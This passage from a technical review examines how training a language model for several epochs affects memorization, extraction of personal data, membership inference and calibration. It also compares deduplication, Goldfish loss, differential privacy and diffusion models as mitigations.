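Membership inference can succeed on records that are very hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model trained for one epoch, and 713 of them were. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most extractable member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing the correct continuation at least once.

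A single exposure can make a passage detectable as training data without making it practical to extract. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, one exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 per token. A membership inference attack can detect this change by averaging the loss over thousands of tokens and comparing the result with that of a reference model. Extraction requires every token in a passage to be probable. For a 50-token passage with an initial loss of 2.0 per token, the chance of sampling the whole passage is about 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>. Lowering the loss by 0.022 per token triples that chance, so extraction remains practically impossible.

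Hayes and colleagues tested extraction on a small model that had seen its training data only once, so it was unlikely to reproduce much of it. Their result shows that an attacker who can tell a text was in the training data can't necessarily extract it, but it doesn't show that this still holds when a model has seen the text many times.

A membership test can also miss information that the model trained on. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 reword texts from the training data while keeping their details. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary non-members, the attacks flagged at most 0.2% of the reworded texts. A negative result for one version of a person's record therefore doesn't rule out that the model trained on the same facts in different words.

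### Fine-tuning on sensitive records

Fine-tuning carries more risk because the datasets are smaller and often contain private material, such as customer conversations or medical notes. This material also comes at the end of training, with little or no later text to cause forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues measured the risk in models with up to 7 billion parameters, using fine-tuning sets of about 50,000 to 100,000 public texts. They trained small models to predict how well the target would score on a text it had not seen, instead of training full-size reference models. This needed as little as 6% of the computation of their LiRA attacks. On Pythia-6.9B fine-tuned for one epoch, their attack identified 34% of the members in a set of news items, 59% in Wikipedia text and 73% in longer news articles, at a 1% false-positive rate. An attack using loss alone identified only about 1% to 3%.

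Some of these rates are many times higher than the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues found after one exposure during pretraining, although the methods and models differ. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-6.7B, another open model, and found that the true-positive rate of every attack they tried rose with more epochs, at false-positive rates of both 0.1% and 1%.

*JUMP* (2026) reports membership inference results for a fine-tuned diffusion language model. After one epoch, the best attack had an AUC of 0.526 and identified 1.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. After two epochs, these figures were 0.732 and 9.4%. For the versions with the best loss from runs of up to four epochs, they were 0.902 and 46.6%. Loss on non-members also improved each time, so the models predicted unseen text better while revealing more about their training data. This contrasts with Hayes and colleagues' finding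 at low false-positive rates, though they studied a different type of model at a different stage of training.

#### How often a sensitive record appears

A person's email address or phone number may appear in many records of the same fine-tuning set. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how many times such a detail must appear before a model reproduces it. They inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning set of 75,000 examples, each between one and 50 times, and trained four models for three epochs. They then gave each model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the output contained it. The table shows the percentage that each model reproduced, averaged over three training runs.

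| Model | 1 occurrence | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |

VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example, but that protection did not cover the data Noor and colleagues added in fine-tuning.

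Each column of the table uses different addresses and numbers, so some columns could contain ones that are easier to reproduce. To control for this, Noor and colleagues inserted the same 50 details into Gemma-2-2B's data at several frequencies. The model reproduced none of them after one occurrence per epoch, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after 50. The number of occurrences therefore caused most of the increase.

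These numbers don't provide a safe limit for developers. In a second audit, Noor and colleagues chose the training settings that gave each model the best task performance. Gemma-3-1B then reproduced 94% of the details that occurred ten times, compared with 1.1% in the table. It reproduced about 30% of those that occurred once, though this figure varied widely between training runs. Nearly half of the original fine-tuning examples trained the models to find and repeat personal information, which may have made them more likely to produce it than other fine-tuned models would be.

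Noor and colleagues varied the number of copies but always trained for three epochs. Each epoch repeats every copy, so extra epochs add the most exposures to details that are already duplicated. They did not test how much each additional epoch increases extraction.

Membership scores were a poor guide to which details a model would reproduce. On Gemma-2-2B, a recent attack distinguished inserted details from similar ones left out of training with an AUC of 0.738. When Noor and colleagues used the same scores to predict which inserted details the model would reproduce, the AUC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. On Gemma-3-1B, the attack barely detected membership, with an AUC of 0.514, yet the model reproduced 62% of the details that occurred 50 times, a leak that a developer relying on an average membership score would have missed.

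### Personal information in pretrained models

Models also reproduce personal details from ordinary pretraining data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, searched the Pile for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They then prompted Pythia models with up to 80 tokens from before each item and counted exact reproductions, which they call parroting.

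The model with 6.9 billion parameters parroted 13.6% of the items, and the one with 160 million parroted 2.7%. For the larger model, the rate was about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and 3% to 5% for phone numbers. The models were about five times as likely to produce the correct area code as the full phone number, and an area code alone can show where a person lives.

Subramani and colleagues compared models of different sizes, prompts of different lengths and stages from the second half of a single training run, but they did not test the effect of epochs. Average similarity between the models' output and the real details changed little over that half, but this comparison doesn't separate repeated exposure to the same items from longer training. They also did not count how often each item occurred in the Pile. An address in the footer of a mailing list could have hundreds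 of copies, while a model might construct another address from a name earlier in the prompt. The 13.6% figure shows that pretrained models can reveal personal details without any special attack, but it doesn't measure how much a second or fourth epoch would add.

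## Deduplication and training methods that limit memorization

Developers can limit memorization by removing extra copies of the same text before training, or by changing what the model learns each time it sees a passage during training. Most already deduplicate their data. But if they then train for several epochs, the model still sees each passage several times, and it isn't obvious how much deduplication limits memorization in that case.

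### Finding the copies

Comparing every pair of documents in a web-scale dataset would take far too long. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used two faster methods, one for exact repeats and one for near-copies.

To find exact repeats, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one long sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The entries "ana" and "anana" are neighbors because "ana" occurs twice in the word. Repeated passages in a dataset also become neighbors, so a single scan down the list finds every repeat. When two documents shared a string of at least 50 tokens, the team cut it from one of them.

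This method misses pages built from a template, such as flight advertisements that are identical except for the cities and dates. For these, Lee and colleagues split each document into overlapping five-token sequences. The overlap between two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A technique called MinHash estimates the overlap without comparing the full texts. It gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers, arranged in 450 groups of 20, and flags two documents if all the numbers in at least one group match. The probability of a flag is

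P = 1 − (1 − s<sup>20</sup>)<sup>450</sup>

The probability that a pair of documents is flagged is 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6. Lee and colleagues then compared the flagged pairs directly.

The creators of C4 had already removed repeated text from it, but Lee and colleagues still found that 3% of its documents were near-duplicates and 7% of its tokens were part of exact repeats. One 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times.

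### Less copying after deduplication

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 dataset, one on a version without near-duplicates, and one on a version without exact repeats. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that fell within a stretch of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one epoch, the share was 1.93% for the original data, 0.19% without near-duplicates, and 0.14% without exact repeats, a 10- to 14-fold reduction.

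The three models had similar loss on held-out text with no duplicates in the training data, but they differed at least tenfold in how much they copied. This is further evidence against premise 2, that models with equal held-out loss are otherwise alike.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models regenerate a sequence as its number of copies in the training data rises. A sequence with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a unique one, whereas it would appear only ten times as often if models reproduced text in proportion to its frequency. They also generated a million texts from each of two models. The model trained on ordinary C4 produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, and the model trained without exact repeats produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

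Kandpal and colleagues measured this twentyfold reduction on models that Lee and colleagues had trained, so it doesn't independently confirm the tenfold one. Carlini and colleagues also used these models to confirm that deduplication reduces memorization. All three results therefore come from one dataset and one model size. The figure of 1,000 may also partly reflect the kind of text that tends to have many copies, not just the number of copies.

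Deduplication needs only ordinary processors, and it made the datasets up to 19% smaller, which saves training time. The main drawback is that it removes some text that was worth repeating. Lee and colleagues point out that an attribution often recurs across documents, so removing repeats could leave a quotation without its source.

### Altered copies and translations

Deduplication can leave behind copies that differ by a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested how much these copies add to memorization in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated 100-token passages, made altered copies of each, and continued training four existing models on data that contained them. They used membership inference to estimate how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

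A copy with ten of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. A copy with a random token inserted after every 20 original ones contributed 0.83 times as much. Wording mattered much more than meaning. Paraphrases by three chat models contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and those that shared more word sequences with the original contributed more.

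Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose passages with about 1,000 exact copies and estimated that, for each passage, removing 50-token repeats would still leave about 2,500 altered copies within 20 token edits. Each altered copy would contribute more than 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. Many altered copies come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. These passages are unusual, but more than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama have at least 1,000 exact copies. Removing shorter repeats, such as those of 20 tokens, would catch more altered copies but would also cut useful text from many documents.

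A text and its translation share meaning but almost no wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes that each would make to a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts. In more capable models, they were increasingly similar, so training on the translation partly repeated what the model had learned from the original.

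Kazdan and colleagues express this as an effective number of texts:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of training texts, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the learning signal that depends on meaning rather than wording. For a billion texts with 100 million meanings, the effective number is about 909 million when ρ is 0.01 and 167 million when it is 0.5. The same corpus is therefore more repetitive for a more capable model. Close matches also become disproportionately common as a corpus grows. Among 190 million educational web pages, similarity between nearest neighbors rose steadily in samples of up to about a million pages and much faster in samples of more than ten million. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the sample size.

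The two studies measured different things. A model can learn an article's content again from a French translation without getting better at reciting the English wording. Kazdan and colleagues studied learning signals and loss rather than memorization, and their training runs testing the effect on loss used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute for semantic ones. Shilov and colleagues used small models and caution that meaning might matter more in larger ones trained from scratch. Rewording is already a privacy concern, though, because the Hubble models learned people's details well from reworded biographies, and a search for matching text would not remove those biographies.

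### Several epochs on deduplicated data

If duplicates cause memorization, training for several epochs on a deduplicated corpus might seem to cancel the benefit of deduplication. The table gives exposure counts for two hypothetical documents, one with 100 copies in the original corpus and one with a single copy.

| Training | Document with 100 copies | Document with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus, one epoch | 100 | 1 |
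| Original corpus, four epochs | 400 | 4 |
| Deduplicated corpus, one epoch | 1 | 1 |
| Deduplicated corpus, four epochs | 4 | 4 |

Training for R epochs multiplies every document's count by R, so deduplication lowers the first document's count by a factor of 100 however long training lasts. That document would reach 100 exposures again only after 100 epochs on the deduplicated corpus. But deduplication doesn't help with the second document, whose count still rises from one to four over four epochs, as it does for every other unique text.

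Deduplication can lead to more epochs. SlimPajama's developers removed 49.6% of the original dataset by size. To train for the same number of tokens on what remains, a developer has to make about two passes instead of one, which doubles how often the model sees each document that was already unique.

Kandpal and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the net effect of deduplicating data and then training on it for more epochs. In a 117-million-parameter model, doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often training sequences reappeared in the output, regardless of how many copies the data contained. If each doubling has this effect, training for four epochs instead of one raises the rate ninefold. Reducing ten copies to one lowers it about a thousandfold. A passage that began with ten copies would then appear about 110 times less often after four epochs on deduplicated data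 than after one epoch on the original data. A passage that was always unique would appear nine times as often, though from a very low starting rate.

Lee and colleagues' models provide a more direct test, but only up to two epochs. In the second epoch, the copied share of the output rose from 0.19% to 0.26% in the model trained without near-duplicates, and from 0.14% to 0.17% in the model trained without exact repeats. It fell from 1.93% to 1.57% in the model trained on the original data, which exposure counts can't explain. Deduplication still reduced copying after the second epoch, but removing near-duplicates cut it by a factor of 6 instead of 10, and removing exact repeats cut it by a factor of 9 instead of 14.

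A developer who chooses the number of epochs by held-out loss could train for many more than two. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 146 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens, loss was lowest at 59 epochs, with or without additional deduplication. After 59 epochs, even a passage with no duplicates has an exposure count of 59.

#### Spacing and timing

Repeats from extra epochs are usually further apart than duplicates within a corpus. Repeating a corpus of 100 billion tokens brings each passage back about every 100 billion tokens, while a passage with 100 copies scattered through the corpus recurs about every billion tokens. In the Hubble experiments, models memorized less when the same copies were spread through more text. Seeing a passage again in an extra epoch should therefore usually add less memorization than seeing a duplicate, especially in a large corpus.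 But a fine-tuning set of a few million tokens leaves the model little time to forget between epochs.

The learning rate schedule can affect whether a model memorizes early or late training data more strongly. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in fine-tuning data at OpenAI, repeating each code eight times. They scored how highly the finished model ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possibilities, with a maximum score of 13.3. With a constant learning rate, the median score was 3.7 for codes that appeared early in training and 13.3 for those that appeared late. With a learning rate that declined during training, the median was 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for late ones.

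When a model that processes both text and images was trained with a declining learning rate, it memorized repeated examples more if their two appearances were further apart. This may be because the first appearance then came while the updates were still large. Spacing out repeats is therefore not a reliable defense by itself.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that heavily repeated codes made other codes easier to recover. The median score for codes that appeared four times rose from 3.4 to the maximum when the same training set included codes that appeared more often. Removing heavily repeated records might therefore protect similar records too, although the researchers didn't test deduplication.

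### Goldfish loss

Some methods keep the repeated text in the training data but make it harder for the model to reproduce. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposed Goldfish loss, which excludes about one in every k tokens from the loss calculation. The model still uses these tokens as context, but it is never trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each excluded token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

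The program has to skip the same tokens every time. With k = 4, if the choice were random on each pass, the chance that a given token had been skipped every time would fall from 25% after one epoch to 0.4% after four, so the model would soon have trained on almost the whole passage. Hans and colleagues instead use a hash function to turn the preceding 13 tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and skip the next token if the number is below 1/k. The same 13 tokens always give the same number, so a passage has the same gaps in every epoch, and nearly the same gaps when it appears on another website with a different header.

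Skipping tokens during training protects long passages most. Suppose a model gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 and each skipped token a probability of 0.95. If training skips about one token in three (k = 3), the chance of sampling 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it falls only from 98% to 75%. A short secret may contain no skipped tokens. With k = 4, a four-token code has about a 32% chance of having none skipped.

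In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them with the standard loss and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4. They also pretrained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k = 3 or 4, the models' continuations overlapped with the real text about as much as those of a model that had never trained on the passages. Benchmark scores hardly changed.

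The method requires additional training. At k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. With the extra tokens, Hans and colleagues reached nearly the same held-out loss as with standard training. A developer with no fresh text would have to repeat the data more, training for about 5.3 epochs instead of four.

Goldfish loss offers much less protection against membership inference, because the model still learns from most tokens. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack based on loss identified more than 95% of the repeated passages in the standard model and under 10% with goldfish loss at k = 3 or 4. Another attack that also used the text's compressibility still identified over 60%. Goldfish loss is also weaker against altered copies, because changing one word changes the hash for the next 13 tokens. Two versions of a passage can therefore have different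 gaps, and the model can learn from one version what it skipped in the other.

#### Recall of repeated books

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, showed how much a model can recite after standard training. (A different Xu team proposed a scaling law for repeated data.) They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages. They added 8,192-token excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each count they tested.

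Xu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of each excerpt. The model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts with 128 exposures, and for 46 of those with 32 exposures. With fewer than eight exposures, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. They also used an overlap score that gives partial credit, which is about 0.18 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical texts. For excerpts with 128 exposures, the largest model's score stayed high however long the prompt was.

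Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained both Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a variant of Goldfish loss. They report that this loss suppressed verbatim recall even after 128 exposures, and that the models still performed well on other tasks.

This is encouraging for large models, but Goldfish loss alone doesn't explain the difference from Xu and colleagues' results. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as they used, so 128 exposures made up a much smaller share of its training, which itself reduces memorization. The matched comparisons by Hans and colleagues, and by Singh and colleagues on repeated Wikipedia pages, are better evidence for the effect of Goldfish loss.

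Tests of verbatim recall from books also don't measure whether a model can restate a passage's facts, reveal a short personal detail, or give away that the passage was in its training data. In Xu and colleagues' models, recall was highest when the prompt came from the beginning of a training excerpt and fell sharply when it came from further in. A test that takes its prompts from further in could therefore miss text that the model has stored. As a defense, Xu and colleagues moved sensitive text deeper into the training excerpts. This made the text much harder to extract and didn't harm general performance.

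### Differential privacy

Unlike goldfish loss, differentially private training comes with a guarantee. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any possible trained model by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single example. The training program limits how much each example can contribute to an update, then adds random noise.

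The guarantee weakens with every epoch because each pass uses the same examples again. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. If one pass has an ε of 1, four passes have an ε of 4, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to 55. Under more precise accounting for the usual type of noise, the privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of passes, so it is about twice as large after four epochs as after one. To keep the original guarantee, the developer has to roughly double the noise in each update, which makes it harder for the model to learn.

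Duplicates weaken the guarantee of differential privacy, which covers one example at a time and treats each copy as a separate example. A developer knows the number of epochs and can add noise to compensate, but may not know how many copies of a document the data contains. If there are ten, the bound on ε for the document as a whole is ten times as large. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers who use differential privacy still need to deduplicate. Hans and colleagues note that differential privacy can make models less useful and takes a lot of computation, especially for large models.

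### Token dropout

Wang and colleagues designed EntroDrop, a form of token dropout, to keep repeated data useful for longer. It replaces a random selection of the tokens that the model reads with a neutral placeholder, and makes a new selection each time. It selects only from the more predictable tokens, such as the most predictable half, and only in the scarce data that the developer is repeating. It replaces few tokens at first and more as the risk of overfitting grows.

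In models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, EntroDrop improved results on mathematics and programming more than weight decay and other common forms of regularization did. It also delayed the drop in accuracy that follows too many epochs. The method needs to measure each token's predictability only once, which adds less than 1/N to the compute for a run with N epochs.

These gains in accuracy don't show that the models memorized less. Hans and colleagues argue that random masking can't prevent memorization, because over many epochs the model sees every part of the passage. EntroDrop could even increase memorization if developers use it to train for more epochs.

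### Diffusion language models

Most language models learn to predict text from left to right, so each epoch repeats the same task. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in gaps. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones from the text on both sides. The gaps change with every pass, so the same passage provides many different tasks.

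In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 standard (autoregressive) models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, the best standard model trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500. They also estimated R\*, the constant in Muennighoff and colleagues' formula that sets how quickly repeated data loses value. It was about 500 for diffusion models and about 15 for standard ones. By that formula, training for 100 epochs is worth about as much as training once on 91 times as much unique text for a diffusion model, but only 16 times as much for a standard model.

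However, diffusion models need more computation. In earlier single-epoch comparisons, they needed up to 16 times as much to match a standard model. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, standard models did better at first, and diffusion models overtook them only after many more passes over the data.

Diffusion language models may also reveal less of their training data. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave diffusion and autoregressive models the text that came before personal details in the training data, and the diffusion models reproduced substantially fewer of those details. How much a diffusion model reproduces depends on how many tokens it fills in at once. When it fills in fewer at a time, each correct token helps it predict the next ones, so it is more likely to reproduce the original exactly. Luo and colleagues proved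 this under the assumption that more correct context never makes recovering the original less likely, and their experiments supported it.

Their comparison varied model size and generation method but not the number of epochs. Training a diffusion model for 100 epochs instead of four would expose it to each document 25 times as often, which could offset some or all of the reduction in leakage. *JUMP* reports that extra epochs also made a fine-tuned diffusion model more vulnerable to membership inference.

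## Calibration: whether confidence still matches accuracy

Calibration concerns a model's answers to new questions, unlike memorization and membership inference, which involve text it has trained on. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

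ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/n) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n is the number of answers and n<sub>b</sub> is the number in bin b, so bins with more answers count for more. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)<sup>2</sup>, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right.

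| Model | Confidence and results | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on five questions (three right), 0.6 on five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.6 on all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.8 on five questions (four right), 0.4 on five (two right) | 0 | 0.200 |

Model A is overconfident by 0.3 on half the questions and well calibrated on the rest, so its ECE is 0.15. Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers to check. Model C's confidence does, and its lower Brier score reflects this. (With only ten questions, luck would have a large effect on both measures, so real tests use hundreds or thousands.)

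### Confidence in tokens, answers and words

Training directly adjusts the probability of the next token, and researchers can use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the letter the model chooses. For longer answers, they have to combine the probabilities of many tokens. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, take the geometric mean. (This is not the Wang team that designed EntroDrop.) If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.78, but the chance of generating all four tokens is only 0.36. Neither number is necessarily the chance that the answer is right, since a model may divide its probability between two correct wordings. Researchers can also generate several answers and check how well they agree.

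A model can also state its confidence, for example by writing "I am 90% sure". It predicts those words like any others, so they may not match its token probabilities. The fine-tuning experiments described below all measured token probabilities or agreement between answers, so they don't show whether repeated data makes a model sound more certain.

### Why repetition can reward certainty

Suppose that a certain opening continues with "yes" in 60% of new texts and "no" in the other 40%. If a model gives "yes" a probability of q, its expected loss on new text is

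L(q) = −0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The expected loss is lowest when q is 0.6, the true probability. In a single pass over fresh data, each occurrence of the opening is a new draw from the same distribution, so minimizing the loss pushes q toward 0.6 on average.

Now suppose the training data contains the opening only once, followed by "yes". Further epochs provide no new evidence about how often "no" would follow, but in each one the model can still lower its loss by making "yes" more probable. The table compares a calibrated model with one that has trained on the passage until it gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

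| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training passage | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss on new text | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Accuracy on new text | 60% | 60% |
| ECE on new text | 0 | 0.39 |
| Brier score on new text | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The model's first choice is "yes" in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't change, and a benchmark that counts only right answers wouldn't detect the problem.

This example assumes that the model applies its certainty about the training passage to new text, which may not happen. If the opening occurred in 100 training passages, about 60 would continue with "yes". Repeating them all would still train the model toward a probability near 0.6, as long as it couldn't tell the passages apart. A large model often can tell them apart, because the earlier text differs, and it may store each ending without changing its predictions elsewhere. Only experiments can show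 how much of the certainty carries over.

### Calibration after pretraining on repeated data

Overconfidence on new text raises held-out loss, so held-out loss is a better measure of calibration than of memorization. But higher accuracy can offset that increase, so equal held-out loss doesn't guarantee equal calibration, contrary to premise 2. For example, on a two-way choice, a model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence has an expected loss of 0.67 nats. A model that is right 70% of the time with 84% confidence also has an expected loss of 0.67 nats, but it is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

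A small difference in loss can also correspond to a noticeable difference in calibration. In the yes-or-no example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.60 has an expected loss 0.011 nats higher. For a model with an average loss of 2 nats per token, that is about 0.5%, the same as the gap that Muennighoff and colleagues found between four epochs and fresh data. Overconfidence could therefore have caused a gap of that size, though nothing shows that it did in their models.

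There appears to be no published measurement of calibration after multi-epoch pretraining, so the closest evidence is loss. In the small models that Yang and colleagues trained, held-out loss eventually rose while training loss kept falling, which would happen if the models were becoming overconfident. Averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of a single model twice as wide. This could also reflect overconfidence, because averaging reduces any certainty that the models don't share. But averaging corrects other errors too, and loss alone can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence.

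Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of the same size for the same number of tokens but different numbers of epochs. Measuring expected calibration error (ECE) on those models would directly test how calibration changes when repeated text replaces fresh text.

### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

The most detailed measurements come from fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests six models with up to 14 billion parameters on translation, question answering and mathematics. It calculates 12 confidence scores for each model on each task, giving 216 combinations.

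They evaluated each score with the prediction-rejection ratio, discarding answers from least to most confident and tracking the average quality of the rest. A ratio of 1 means this worked as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means it worked no better than discarding at random. The ratio depends on how confidence ranks the answers, not on the confidence values themselves. If model C in the ten-question example raised its confidence from 0.8 to 0.99 and from 0.4 to 0.9, its ratio would stay the same, but its ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.35.

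After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. This near-even split is weak evidence about the usual direction of change, because some of the scores rise with confidence and others fall. On the translation task, for example, fine-tuning a small model called BART raised the ratio by 0.209 for average token probability and lowered it by 0.208 for average token entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, so both results probably reflect the same change, but the tally counts one as an improvement and the other as a deterioration.

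The results for individual answers are more informative. The researchers compared each model's answers to test questions after the first epoch with its answers at the end of fine-tuning, measuring confidence by average token probability. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, answers that gained confidence while getting worse outnumbered those that lost confidence while getting better. The largest effect was in Llama 3.1 8B on a reading-comprehension test, where 51% of answers gained confidence while getting worse and 12% did the reverse. Flan-T5, an older and much smaller model, showed the opposite pattern on translation, where 2% of answers gained confidence while getting worse and 80% lost confidence while getting better.

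When the researchers measured calibration after each of ten epochs, average token probabilities on the test questions tended to keep rising. On two of the three tasks, the models were slightly more confident about questions that resembled the training data. Both findings suggest that some of the certainty carries over to new questions.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* also gives an example of the effect on users. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. Afterward, it answered that lightning never does, with a confidence of 0.70. A user who accepted only answers with confidence above 0.5 would have rejected the right answer and accepted the wrong one.

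The ten-epoch runs don't separate repetition from longer training, since each epoch adds both. Another experiment in the same study comes closer by fixing the length of training at 2,500 updates and varying the number of examples from 100 to 2,000. At the usual batch size of eight, that is 200 passes over the smallest set and ten over the largest. The ratio differed significantly between set sizes in only 13 of the 216 combinations, compared with 31 when the researchers fixed the number of epochs and let the length vary. Much of the apparent effect of dataset size therefore seems to come from the length of training. The remaining differences could be due to repetition or to having fewer unique examples, because at a fixed length one can't change without the other. With only three runs per setting, the experiment could also have missed smaller effects.

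### Early and late checkpoints

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models early and later in fine-tuning, using SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. If all of the final calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was 99.7%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained more accuracy, rising from 95.3% to 96.7%, with a much smaller increase in ECE, from 2.4% to 3.1%.

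This comparison shows the effect of further fine-tuning, not of repetition. The best-calibrated early version was either the pretrained model or the model after 5 to 15 updates. SciQ has 11,679 training questions, so at ordinary batch sizes those updates cover a small part of one epoch. Calibration could have started to worsen before the model saw any question twice.

Xie and colleagues also trained image classifiers for a known number of epochs. One of them, ResNet-50, made 200 passes over 45,000 small pictures. Its ECE was lowest around epoch 60 and then rose, while accuracy improved slightly. By the end, the network was almost as confident about pictures it had been unsure of at epoch 60 as it was about the easy ones. This is what the yes-or-no example predicts for repeated data. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its previous value at epochs 60, 120 and 160, so repetition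 may not be the only cause.

### Material the model already knows

Wang and colleagues found that calibration during fine-tuning depends on whether the model already knows the answers. They asked Llama 3 8B each training question many times, with different examples in the prompt. They classed a question as known if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never got it right, even when its answers were sampled. They then fine-tuned the model on either known or unknown questions from OpenBookQA, a science test, using the same number of questions in each case.

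When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy on the test set stopped improving after about 200 updates, but its confidence kept rising, eventually averaging above 85% on both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. At 600 updates, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in the model trained on unknown questions (AUC 0.85) than in the one trained on known questions (0.77). In mixed datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher when more of the questions were known. Wang and colleagues saw the same trend in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

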